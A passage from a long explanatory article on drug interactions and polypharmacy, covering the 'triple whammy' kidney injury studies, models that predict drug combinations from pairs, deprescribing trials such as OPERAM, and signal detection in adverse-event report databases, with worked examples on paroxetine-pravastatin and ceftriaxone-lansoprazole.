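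The nateglinide result differed from what laboratory tests suggested. CYP2C9 and CYP3A4 break nateglinide down, and in the laboratory gemfibrozil inhibits CYP2C9 more strongly than CYP2C8. But the body converts gemfibrozil into a product that disables CYP2C8, which probably explains much of the difference between the two diabetes drugs.

### Blood pressure drugs, diuretics and painkillers

Blood vessels in the kidney can back each other up, as enzymes can. The kidney filters blood under pressure, which it adjusts by narrowing or widening the small vessels on either side of each filter. Diuretics, which make the body lose salt and water, can reduce blood volume. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen narrow the vessel leading into the filter. The kidney can compensate by narrowing the vessel leading out, but ACE inhibitors and the related angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) weaken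 this response. Filtration may then fall sharply, which doctors call acute kidney injury. Because this is a pharmacodynamic interaction, the M12 tests would not cover it.

Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, looked for the effect in the records of 487,372 British patients on blood pressure drugs. They left out people with a history of kidney disease. Over an average follow-up of about six years, 2,215 patients went into hospital with acute kidney injury, a rate of 7 per 10,000 person-years. They matched each of these patients with up to ten similar patients who had not had a kidney injury, and compared the drugs the two groups were taking.

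The study compared people on the same types of blood pressure drug with and without a painkiller, to reduce confounding by indication, in which the illness and not the drug raises the risk. Adding a painkiller to only a diuretic, or only an ACE inhibitor or ARB, did not clearly raise the rate of kidney injury. Adding one to a diuretic taken with an ACE inhibitor or ARB raised the rate by 31% (95% confidence interval 12% to 53%). The increase was 82% in the first 30 days and had disappeared after 90 days, possibly because people used fewer painkillers over time, or because the most vulnerable patients were injured early.

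A 31% increase on 7 cases per 10,000 person-years is about 2 extra cases, although people who need two blood pressure drugs probably start from a higher rate. McGill University's *Absolute risk still low, but doctors and patients should be vigilant* (2013) also describes the risk to individuals as small. The danger is greater for older people. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* (Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues, 2025) studied Japanese patients with a median age of 78. Those on a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor or similar drug had 9.6 kidney injuries per 1,000 person-years, and those who added a painkiller had 20.0. Patients typically took all three for about a week, so the risk from a single course was still small, and 54 of 41,904 people had a kidney injury.

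The British study's records missed painkillers bought without a prescription, which would tend to hide an effect. Doctors may also have avoided giving painkillers to the patients most at risk. Nitsch and Tomlinson warn in an accompanying editorial, *Safety of coprescribing NSAIDs with multiple antihypertensive agents*, that the estimates for two drugs were too imprecise to show that those combinations are safe.

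That imprecision also makes it hard to say that three drugs are worse than two. In an analysis that excluded people who had recently been in hospital, Lapi and colleagues found rate ratios of 1.08 for a diuretic with a painkiller, 0.92 for an ACE inhibitor or ARB with a painkiller, and 1.33 for all three. If these estimates are treated as independent, the painkiller's effect was 1.23 times as large with both blood pressure drugs as with a diuretic alone (95% confidence interval about 0.87 to 1.74). The interval includes 1, so the third drug may have made no difference.

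A newer study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly. It compared different periods in the life of each of 92,880 Japanese patients who had suffered a kidney injury, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as their genes. The risk was almost the same on all three types of drug as on just a diuretic and a painkiller (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19). The researchers conclude that this pair causes most of the danger.

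But their method can't fully account for a patient becoming suddenly ill. Kidney injury was nearly ten times as common during periods on a diuretic alone as during periods on none of the drugs, and diuretics surely don't cause all of that increase. Doctors often start or increase them when heart failure gets worse, and worsening heart failure itself endangers the kidneys. When the researchers counted only each patient's first injury, the risk on all three drugs was less than half the risk on just the diuretic and painkiller. An ACE inhibitor is very unlikely to protect the kidneys that well in this situation. Doctors may have stopped it in the sickest patients.

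The British and Japanese studies support caution about adding a painkiller to the other two drugs, but they do not show whether all three drugs are needed to cause the harm. The kidney's backup mechanism is a good reason to think they might be, though the patient data could also reflect a single dangerous pair among the three.

### How well pairs predict larger combinations

If pair results usually predicted the effects of larger combinations, the 561 million triples would matter much less. Some laboratory research suggests that they do. Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism-independent method for predicting response to multidrug combinations in bacteria*, measured how fast bacteria grew in mixtures of antibiotics and other drugs. They found that measurements of single drugs and pairs were enough to predict growth under larger mixtures. For three drugs, their formula is

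g₁₂₃ = g₁g₂₃ + g₂g₁₃ + g₃g₁₂ − 2g₁g₂g₃

where each g is the growth rate with the numbered drugs present, as a share of normal. For example, if each drug alone leaves growth at 0.8 and each pair leaves it at 0.5, the formula predicts 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8³, or about 0.18. Bliss independence, which uses only the single drugs, would predict 0.51. The pair measurements therefore greatly change the prediction, and the formula assumes that the third drug adds no further interaction of its own.

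*Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs* (Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to different doses. Its model uses measurements of drug pairs at a few doses to predict the effects of larger combinations at all doses. The predictions were accurate for existing antibiotic data and for an experiment with three cancer drugs at eight doses each.

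Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They grew the bacterium in combinations of two to five antibiotics, including 1,512 three-drug and 13,608 five-drug mixtures at various doses. Interactions involving three or more drugs became more frequent as they added drugs. In some of these, the mixture had a stronger effect than the single drugs would predict. That is compatible with Wood and colleagues' method, because the pairs might already account for the extra effect. But the researchers also found more "emergent antagonism", in which a mixture had a weaker effect than its smaller combinations predicted, so pair data alone would give the wrong prediction.

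The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A formula can predict growth well on average and still fail for particular mixtures. As with pairs, whether an interaction counts as new also depends on the formula used to calculate the expected effect.

These experiments are a weak guide to side effects in patients. In a dish, the researcher sets the concentration of each drug, so one drug cannot raise another's level by blocking its breakdown in the liver, as gemfibrozil and itraconazole do to repaglinide. The experiments also measure the average growth of huge numbers of cells, while a harmful combination may injure one patient in a thousand. The formulas need measurements for every pair at relevant doses, which doctors almost never have for a patient on ten medicines.

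Combining the results of separate studies, as ICH recommends for its complex scenarios, is still useful for patients. But even a method that was right about 99% of triples would, on average, get about one wrong for a patient on ten medicines. Most of those errors would probably be harmless, but the doctor could not tell which triple to worry about.

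## How much harm polypharmacy causes

Estimates of the harm from drug combinations range from about 1% of hospital admissions to more than half of hospital patients, largely because researchers count different things. Some count potential interactions, meaning pairs of a patient's medicines that a reference work or computer program flags as risky. Others count only interactions that injured someone. Cohort studies compare people on many medicines with people on few and count every death, fall or admission, whatever caused it.

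### From flagged pairs to injured patients

Potential interactions are very common. Zheng, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Drug-drug interactions and their harmful effects in hospitalised patients*, combined earlier studies and found that 33% of general hospital patients and 67% of intensive care patients had at least one during their stay. Hughes, Bennett and Cahir (2025), in *The risk and cost of drug-drug interactions in an older population*, looked only for severe ones. They checked the medicines of 782 people aged 65 and over, admitted urgently to a Dublin hospital, against a list of 28,225 interactions. They found at least one potential severe interaction in 40.4% of patients.

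Far fewer patients are harmed by a drug interaction than take drugs that could interact. *Adverse drug reactions caused by drug-drug interactions reported to Croatian Agency* examined 1,209 reports of side effects in people taking more than one drug. Potential interactions appeared in 468 reports, but the researchers blamed an interaction for the side effect in only 94 of those (20%). All these patients had already suffered a side effect, so the share harmed among everyone taking drugs that could interact is surely much lower.

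The usual benchmark for hospital admissions due to drug interactions is a 2014 meta-analysis by Dechanont and colleagues, covering 13 studies. According to Pharmacy Magazine's *Interactions 'a significant cause' of hospitalisations*, interactions accounted for a median of 1.1% of admissions and 0.1% of hospital visits, such as visits to an emergency department. Among people admitted because of a drug's side effects, the figure was 22.2%.

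Older patients fare worse. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* found an interaction with visible effects in 4.3% of admissions. It also cites an Italian study that found a rate of 5.5% among emergency department admissions, and other studies with rates from 0% to 18%. The results depend on the patients' age, how many medicines they take and how certain researchers must be before they blame an interaction.

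A rough calculation from a different study gives a similar answer. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki, 2026) describes research in which side effects caused 16.5% of urgent medical admissions. Of the side effects, 29.4% involved an interaction and around 40% were avoidable. If the 29.4% also holds for the side effects that led to admission, interactions contributed to about 4.9% of urgent medical admissions.

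If a hospital admitted 10,000 older patients, about 4,000 would have a severe potential interaction, based on the Dublin figure. An interaction would have visible effects in about 430, based on the 4.3% rate.

A few combinations seem to cause much of the harm, and many of them cause bleeding. In the 13-study meta-analysis, aspirin was involved in 23.5% of the interactions that led to admission, and other anti-inflammatory painkillers in 12.9%. Hughes and colleagues compared patients admitted because of a side effect with a random sample of patients admitted for other reasons. Having a severe potential interaction of any kind did not clearly change the odds of a side-effect admission (adjusted odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.28), but pairs that increase bleeding raised those odds by 83% (35% to 144%). The most common of these pairs were aspirin with warfarin, aspirin with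 the newer anticoagulant apixaban, and warfarin with the heart rhythm drug amiodarone.

The full list of severe interactions probably did so badly because it includes many pairs that rarely hurt anyone. For example, the second most common pair in the Dublin patients was the heart drug bisoprolol with the anaesthetic lidocaine. People living at home most likely use lidocaine as a pain-relief patch, which puts little of it into the blood.

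### Sicker people take more medicines

In the Dublin data, severe potential interactions in general had little association with ending up in hospital with a side effect once Hughes and colleagues accounted for differences between the patients. The odds ratio was 1.33 from the raw counts and 1.02 after adjustment. Of the patients with a severe potential interaction, 81% took ten or more medicines and 18% had heart failure, compared with 39% and 8% of the others, so they were more likely to end up in hospital with a side effect even without the interaction.

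This is confounding by indication, and it affects every study that links the number of medicines to death. *Polypharmacy occurrence and the related risk of premature death among older adults* followed 1,338,058 people in Denmark. Those with polypharmacy died at 6.42 times the rate of those without it. Adjusting for age, sex, income, number of chronic conditions and several other factors reduced the ratio to 3.95, and another method of adjustment reduced it to 3.28.

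Even the adjusted figure may be mostly confounding. Imagine 1,000 people with mild heart failure, of whom 5% die within a year, and 1,000 with severe heart failure, of whom 20% die. Doctors give many medicines to 200 of the mild cases and 800 of the severe ones, and the medicines have no effect on survival. Among the 1,000 people on many medicines, 10 + 160 = 170 die. Among the other 1,000, 40 + 40 = 80 die. Polypharmacy appears to more than double the death rate, and adjusting for the number of conditions would not help, because everyone has one condition.

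*Polypharmacy in Older Adults* reports on the Moli-sani study, which followed 5,631 older Italians. After adjustment, the ratio for long-term polypharmacy fell from 1.22 to 1.03 for cancer deaths, which is no clear increase, and from 2.89 to 1.52 for deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Many of the most common medicines treat the heart and circulation, so this pattern could arise if the adjustment missed some of the severity of people's heart disease. Harm from the heart medicines themselves could also produce it.

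Adjustment can also raise the estimate. In *The impact of polypharmacy on health outcomes in the aged*, the ratio for death within a year rose from 1.75 to 2.37 after adjustment, although both figures are imprecise.

Studies of falls have the same problem. Pstrągowski and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 49,609 people injured in falls, in which each additional medicine was associated with 2% higher odds of an injurious fall. Ten more medicines would correspond to about 22% higher odds. Even if the medicines caused all of this increase, polypharmacy would account for only about one injurious fall in twenty. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers adjusted for whether people took drugs that make falls more likely, such as sedatives. The adjustment shows whether the number of medicines matters beyond the particular drugs, but it leaves some of the harm those drugs do out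 of the estimate.

Taking more medicines probably does some harm in itself, because every prescription is another chance for a mistake. Molokhia and Majeed cite an English study that found prescribing or monitoring errors within a year in 30% of patients on five or more medicines and 47% of those on ten or more. After adjustment, the risk of an error rose by 16% with each additional medicine.

### What happens when doctors review the medicines

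A randomised trial avoids confounding by indication, because chance decides who gets the intervention. The best-known trial of medication review is OPERAM, which Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021) report in *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*. It enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 and over in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. All had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five medicines, and the median number of medicines was nine.

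The researchers randomised the hospital doctors, so that all of a doctor's patients were in the same group. In the intervention group, another doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's medicines with software based on the STOPP/START criteria. STOPP lists drugs that older people should usually avoid, and START lists useful drugs that doctors often leave out. The team discussed its recommendations with the patient and the hospital doctor, then sent a report to the patient's GP. This took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

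| Outcome | Usual care | Medication review |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of long-term medicines at two months | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Clinically significant potential interaction at two months | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Unnecessary medicine at two months | 42.1% | 41.8% |
| Missing a recommended medicine at two months | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Drug-related hospital admission within a year | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Any hospital admission within a year | 49.4% | 46.4% |
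| Death within a year | 19.4% | 17.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The hazard ratio for drug-related admissions was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.17), so the review could have done anything from preventing nearly a quarter of them to increasing them by a sixth. After a year, quality of life was slightly better in the review group, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

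Blum and colleagues conclude that the review reduced inappropriate prescribing, since doctors carried out at least one recommendation for 62% of the patients who received any. But the groups' prescriptions barely differed at two months, presumably because doctors giving usual care also stopped some unsuitable drugs. OPERAM therefore tested whether a careful review changes patients' outcomes, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if they took far fewer medicines.

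The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blum and colleagues designed it to detect a 30% drop in drug-related admissions, but judged only 41% of those admissions preventable. To achieve a 30% drop, the review would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of the preventable admissions. Preventing a third of them would cut drug-related admissions by about 14%. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 8,000 patients, by the standard sample-size formula with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a doctor.

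Changing prescriptions has proved similarly difficult in other trials. Blum and colleagues describe SENATOR, a trial of 1,537 older hospital patients in which doctors followed only about 15% of the software's advice on drugs, and side effects did not fall. In 2026, *Deprescribing in older patients with hyperpolypharmacy* reported a trial of 318 people aged 75 and over. Deprescribing means stopping or reducing medicines under supervision. Pharmacists trained in it achieved an average of 2.5 such changes per patient in six months, compared with 1.7 under usual care. But the total number of medicines did not differ significantly between the groups, so new prescriptions may have replaced some of the old ones.

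Combining many studies gives much the same result. The largest synthesis that Pstrągowski and colleagues discuss covers 259 studies of deprescribing in more than 300,000 older people, though only 95 of the studies were randomised. The odds ratio was 0.96 for death (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09) and 0.99 for unplanned admissions. Three meta-analyses from the spring of 2026 looked at particular groups:

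- In long-term care homes, the risk ratio for death was 0.98 (0.89 to 1.09), according to *Evaluating the impact of medication review and deprescribing on prescribing appropriateness*.
- Among frail people and those near the end of life, it was also 0.98 in randomised trials (0.81 to 1.19), according to *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults with advanced frailty*, which rates the certainty of its evidence on deaths as very low.
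- In primary care, Christopher, KC and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings*, found no clear effect on the number of medicines, admissions or deaths.

Some results are more hopeful. In the synthesis of 259 studies, randomised trials that tailored deprescribing to each patient found fewer deaths (odds ratio 0.79, 0.63 to 0.99). This was one of several subgroup results and only just reached significance, so it could easily be due to chance. *Deprescribing* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in hospital patients that found 8% fewer readmissions but no effect on deaths.

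The neutral results suggest that stopping medicines carefully does not cause many extra deaths, although they can't exclude a small increase. They also count against the idea that offering medication reviews would prevent most of the excess deaths in the Danish study. But they do not show that the medicines are harmless, because two groups that take nearly the same drugs will suffer nearly the same harm from them.

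Targeting a few dangerous prescriptions may work better. Molokhia and Majeed describe a programme in 33 Scottish medical practices, with about 200,000 patients, that aimed to reduce risky use of anti-inflammatory painkillers and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, including their use alongside warfarin. Practices received training, software to find the patients and small payments for reviewing them. High-risk prescribing fell by 37%. Rates of hospital admission for stomach ulcers or bleeding and for heart failure also fell, but the review does not give the amounts. The improvement in prescribing lasted after the payments ended.

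Stopping a drug can also do harm. In a trial of people over 80 that Pstrągowski and colleagues describe, withdrawing one blood pressure drug kept blood pressure acceptably controlled, but 28% more patients had adverse events. A larger English trial, OPTiMISE2, will measure how withdrawing these drugs affects emergency admissions and deaths after a year. Its protocol, *Optimising Prescription of Treatment In older patients with Mild hypertension*, describes a plan to recruit through about 200 general practices.

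### When more medicines are better

For several serious diseases, drug combinations are the standard treatment because single drugs fail. Tuberculosis treatment usually starts with four drugs. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists drug A and, independently, one in a million resists drug B. An infection of 100 million bacteria then contains about 100 that can survive treatment with A alone, and they will multiply. The chance that it contains any that can survive both drugs is about 1 in 10,000. HIV treatment relies on the same principle, and combinations have turned a fatal infection into one people can live with for decades.

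Combination chemotherapy now cures most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, while single drugs usually brought only temporary relief. For heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly, guidelines recommend four kinds of medicine, each of which helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Many of these patients also need a diuretic, so they can need five medicines for a single disease. *Polypharmacy and risk of mortality among patients with heart failure following hospitalization* found that polypharmacy was associated with a higher risk of death in patients who had few other illnesses, but a lower risk in those who had several. Confounding could affect this result too, but it fits the idea that taking many medicines helps people who have good reasons to take them.

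Older people on many medicines often lack one they need. In OPERAM, about 70% of patients in each group were missing a recommended medicine at two months, and a third of the review team's recommendations were to start a drug. Doctors followed about half of the recommendations to stop a drug but about a quarter of those to start one. For example, they followed 19 of the 80 recommendations to start an ACE inhibitor in patients with heart failure or coronary artery disease.

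Sometimes the missing drug would protect the patient from another drug's side effects. Opioids cause constipation, so people who take them regularly usually need a laxative. The OPERAM team recommended adding a laxative 82 times, and doctors did so 12 times.

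## Detecting harmful combinations from reports and health records

To learn which drug combinations doctors should avoid, regulators and researchers rely mainly on reports from people who suspect a side effect and on the records that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers already keep. Reports can raise suspicion about a pair of drugs that nobody has studied. Records are better for checking that suspicion, because they also include people who took both drugs and were not harmed.

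### How a report reaches the regulator

Suppose a 76-year-old woman who takes digoxin for her heart is given clarithromycin for a chest infection. Four days later she is vomiting, her pulse is slow, and a blood test shows far too much digoxin. If her doctor suspects the antibiotic, he or she can file a spontaneous report, which is a voluntary or legally required report of a suspected side effect. It describes the patient, the event and the medicines she was taking. In the international format, the sender can label each medicine as suspect, interacting, or merely taken at the same time.

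In the United States, doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects to the FDA or the manufacturer. Manufacturers must pass these reports on to the FDA, within 15 days if the side effect is serious and missing from the label. The FDA codes each event with standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that "slow pulse" and "bradycardia" count as the same event. Its staff read individual reports and also screen the whole collection for signals, which are statistical or clinical hints, still to be confirmed, that a drug or combination may cause a harm. US law requires this screening, and each quarter the FDA posts the potential signals it has identified.

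On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaced several older databases, including FAERS, the source of the drug reports used in most published American research. The FDA planned to add reports on medical devices, dietary supplements and tobacco products by the end of May. Before the change, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, using seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run.

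AEMS publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months, so outside researchers can spot a cluster sooner. But the launch did not change what companies have to submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The database still lacks any report that nobody sent and any second drug that the sender left off the form.

The EMA runs a similar database, EudraVigilance, for regulators across the EU. National centres around the world also send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which holds tens of millions of reports and is maintained by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Pooling reports is especially useful for uncommon combinations, because two reports in each of ten countries might go unnoticed until they are combined.

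### Missing reports and missing denominators

Most side effects never reach these databases. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%.

In the earlier example, a new drug and drug B together seriously harmed 20 people. If doctors report 6% of such cases, the regulator can expect about one report. The chance that it gets none is 0.94²⁰, or 29%.

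Interactions that nobody expects are probably reported less often than average. Tatonetti, Fernald and Altman (2011), in *A novel signal detection algorithm for identifying hidden drug-drug interactions*, identify this as a limit on the usual screening methods. A doctor who doesn't know that clarithromycin raises digoxin levels may report digoxin alone, or blame the patient's kidneys and report nothing. Some harms are also easy to miss. *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025) describes torsades de pointes, the dangerous heart rhythm that terfenadine could cause, as rare, difficult to detect and generally under-reported.

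Reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drugs, so they can't show how large a risk is. Twenty reports of bleeding could come from 2,000 users or 2 million. For a single drug, researchers can divide by the number of prescriptions, as the US government study of cerivastatin did. But sales figures don't show how many people took two drugs together.

### Screening reports for one drug

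Because they cannot calculate a rate per patient, analysts calculate a rate per report. They ask whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on everything else, a comparison called disproportionality. Here is a made-up example:

| | Reports with the event | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A named | 40 | 960 |
| Drug A not named | 10,000 | 990,000 |

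The event appears in 4% of the reports on drug A and 1% of the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Many researchers use the odds instead, which gives a reporting odds ratio of (40/960)/(10,000/990,000), or about 4.1. Its 95% confidence interval is 3.0 to 5.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A harm can also look more prominent because the drug has few other side effects and so attracts few other reports. Publicity can increase reports of a particular harm too. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* examined FDA reports from 2004 to 2024 in which a statin was the main suspect. High blood sugar or diabetes appeared in 10.8% of atorvastatin reports (reporting odds ratio 6.1) but only 2.4% of simvastatin reports (1.2). Statins do raise blood sugar slightly, but it is hard to believe that these two differ so much. In the 2010s, thousands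 of American women sued atorvastatin's manufacturer, claiming that the drug had given them diabetes. Lawsuits generate reports, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Screening reports for a pair

For two drugs, analysts need to know how often the event appears in reports that name neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. They use the first three groups to estimate how often to expect it in the fourth. Niklas Norén and co-workers (2008) proposed a widely used method for this, called Omega, in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses it to screen for interactions, according to *Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database*.

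Suppose 200 reports name both drug A and drug B, and the event appears in 20 of them.

| Drugs named | Share of reports with the event | Odds of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 0.0101 |
| A only | 2% | 0.0204 |
| B only | 3% | 0.0309 |
| Both | 10% | 0.1111 |

Omega uses an additive baseline, like the additive model described earlier but with odds. Each drug adds its own excess to the background, so the expected odds for the pair are

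0.0204 + 0.0309 − 0.0101 = 0.0412

This corresponds to 3.96% of reports, or 7.9 of the 200. If either drug alone seems to lower the rate, the method uses the background rate for that drug instead. Omega then compares the observed number of reports, n, with the expected number, E:

Ω = log₂((n + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)) = log₂(20.5/8.4) ≈ 1.28

An Omega of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each extra unit means a doubling. Here there are about 2.4 times as many. The lower end of the 95% interval is

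Ω − 1.96/(ln 2 × √n) = 1.28 − 0.63 ≈ 0.65

This corresponds to 1.6 times the expected number. Because the lower bound is above zero, the pair counts as a signal. *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* describes a Bayesian version of the method, which starts by assuming that the ratio is near 1 and then adjusts it using the reports. The bound from this version is slightly lower, at 0.58, so the pair still counts as a signal.

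The two added halves keep very small numbers from producing exaggerated results. If analysts expected 0.05 reports and received one, the raw ratio would be 20, but omega would be only 1.4, with a lower bound of about −1.4, so a single surprising report would not trigger an alert.

The result also depends on the baseline. Logistic regression, the main alternative, usually multiplies the two drugs' effects. In the example, this would raise the expected number of reports from 7.9 to 11.8 and reduce the lower bound to 0.11. With 18 observed reports instead of 20, the pair would be a signal on the additive baseline but not on the multiplicative one. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* notes that Norén and his co-workers criticised logistic regression for missing several strongly suggestive signals of interactions.

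Even a clear signal shows only that reports on both drugs mentioned the event more often than expected. It does not show that the pair raises a patient's risk 2.4-fold, because the patients who take both may simply be sicker.

Screening also involves a huge number of comparisons. Suppose analysts test 100,000 combinations of two drugs and an event, of which 100 are real interactions. If the method detects half of the real ones and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, it produces 50 true signals and about 2,500 false ones, so only about 2% of the signals are real.

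In 2012, Nicholas Tatonetti and co-workers released TWOSIDES, a public database of about 870,000 statistical links between some 59,000 drug pairs and 1,300 side effects. To find the links, they compared FDA reports that listed both drugs in a pair with reports that listed only one. They matched the reports on the other medicines and illnesses listed, which served as rough substitutes for the medical history that reports often lack. The team also checked some interactions between whole classes of drugs against hospital records and found support for 47 of them. Nobody has confirmed most of the individual links, but researchers often use TWOSIDES to train and test programs that predict interactions. A program can score well on that test by learning the errors in the reports.

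### Paroxetine with pravastatin

Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting drug interactions from adverse-event reports*, describe how a signal can pass several further checks. They looked for pairs of drugs that raise blood sugar, including pairs that no doctor had reported for that reason. To do this, they compared the whole profile of side effects reported for a pair with the profile of drugs known to disturb blood sugar. A pair with a similar profile becomes a suspect even when few reports mention blood sugar itself.

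The strongest new suspected interaction was between the antidepressant paroxetine and the statin pravastatin, two of the most widely prescribed drugs in the world. The researchers then searched hospital records and found 239 patients who had taken both and had blood sugar measurements from before and after. Their blood sugar had risen by an average of 19 mg/dl overall and 48 mg/dl in those with diabetes. The researchers found no such rise in patients who took only one of the drugs, or in general among patients who combined a statin with an antidepressant of paroxetine's type. They also gave both drugs to mice with a condition resembling early diabetes, and the animals' blood sugar rose.

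The agreement between reports, hospital records and mouse experiments is more convincing than any of them alone, because each has different weaknesses. But 239 patients is a small sample, and doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. People who start an antidepressant may change how they eat, and doctors measure blood sugar more often when they already suspect a problem. Russ Altman, who led the group, told Psychiatric News that the clinical significance was still unproven. He advised patients not to change their own medicines. Doctors could check for high blood sugar and consider changing the cholesterol drug if they find it.

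*Web-Scale Pharmacovigilance* looked for the same pair in web searches from 2010, before the interaction became public, and also found a signal. This is weaker support, because a search does not show that anyone took the drugs, and the researchers already knew which pair to look for. Still, search records might include symptoms that patients never mention to a doctor.

### Ceftriaxone with lansoprazole

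Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic that hospitals commonly give by injection for pneumonia and other infections. Lansoprazole is a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), a drug that suppresses stomach acid. Neither was well known for disturbing the heart. Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016), in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, searched 1.8 million FDA reports for pairs of drugs that might lengthen the QT interval, the measure of the heart's electrical recovery that terfenadine also affected. They then checked the suspected pairs in 1.6 million electrocardiograms from a hospital's patients.

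People taking both ceftriaxone and lansoprazole had longer QT intervals than people taking either drug alone, by an average of 12 milliseconds in men and 9 milliseconds in women. Other proton pump inhibitors did not have this effect when combined with ceftriaxone. In laboratory cells, ceftriaxone and lansoprazole together blocked the potassium channel that heart cells use to recover, although the exact mechanism remains unclear.

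An average rise of 12 milliseconds is modest, and most people with a long QT interval never develop a dangerous rhythm. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports in *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science* that the cardiologist Dan Roden wrote that the evidence was not yet strong enough for doctors to tell all patients to avoid the pair, and suggested a small clinical trial.

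Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, instead studied patient outcomes, using the records of 31,152 people who received ceftriaxone and a PPI on the medical wards of 13 hospitals in Ontario. All of them had some reason to take a PPI, which reduces confounding by indication. The adjusted difference accounts for age, illness, other medicines and much else.

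| Outcome in hospital | Lansoprazole | Other PPIs | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.7 points (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Death | 19.9% | 10.1% | 7.4 points (6.1 to 8.8) |

If lansoprazole caused the whole difference, giving it instead of another PPI would lead to one extra dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest for every 59 patients.

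The figures for deaths are a reason for doubt. Even if every extra arrest was fatal, arrests would explain only 1.7 of the 7.4 extra deaths per 100 patients. Most of the rest probably occurred because the patients on lansoprazole were sicker. They were nearly three times as likely to come from a long-term care home, and more than four times as likely to have been admitted because food or fluid had got into their lungs. Lansoprazole comes as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth, which may be why staff chose it for frail people with trouble swallowing. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but a record of where someone lives is a crude measure of frailty.

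Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for deaths. For heart rhythm and arrest, they calculate that an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain away the result only if it had a risk ratio of at least 3.7 with both the choice of lansoprazole and the outcome, which they think is unlikely. However, hospital codes identified only 8 of the 126 events in the lansoprazole group as dangerous rhythms. The other 118 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes besides a long QT interval, and the records contained no electrocardiograms.

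A second cohort study, from a large Japanese hospital database, also found that dangerous heart rhythms and cardiac arrests were more common among patients on both drugs, according to Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole*. Their own study adds little evidence because it had so few cases and no comparison group. Among 146 sudden deaths at one Tokyo hospital, they found three patients who had received both drugs in their last 24 hours. All three were on dialysis, and none of the first heart tracings taken after they collapsed showed the rhythm that a long QT interval typically causes.

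Two reassuring studies do not really contradict the cohorts. *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found few cardiac events on ceftriaxone and no significant difference in QT interval among patients who also took a PPI, but their PPI was pantoprazole. In *Cardiac Event Risk Similar Among Patients on One or Two QT-Prolonging Medications*, Bartelt, Sandberg and colleagues (2025) found similar rates of an abnormal heart rhythm and of heart attacks whether patients took one QT-prolonging drug or two. This is evidence against alarm over every such pair, but an average across many pairs could hide a dangerous one.

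The evidence that combining ceftriaxone with lansoprazole causes harm is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Bai and colleagues recommend avoiding the combination as a precaution, which has little downside because most patients could take another PPI instead. The decision would be much harder if lansoprazole had no substitute.

### Checking suspicions in health records

Researchers also use records to measure interactions that pharmacologists already expect. In a nested case-control study, like the British one on painkillers and kidney injury, they compare people who suffered the harm (cases) with similar people who did not (controls). Everyone in both groups takes the object drug, and the researchers count how many in each group had recently received the precipitant. If 10 of 100 cases and 10 of 1,000 controls had received it, the odds ratio is (10/90)/(10/990), or 11.

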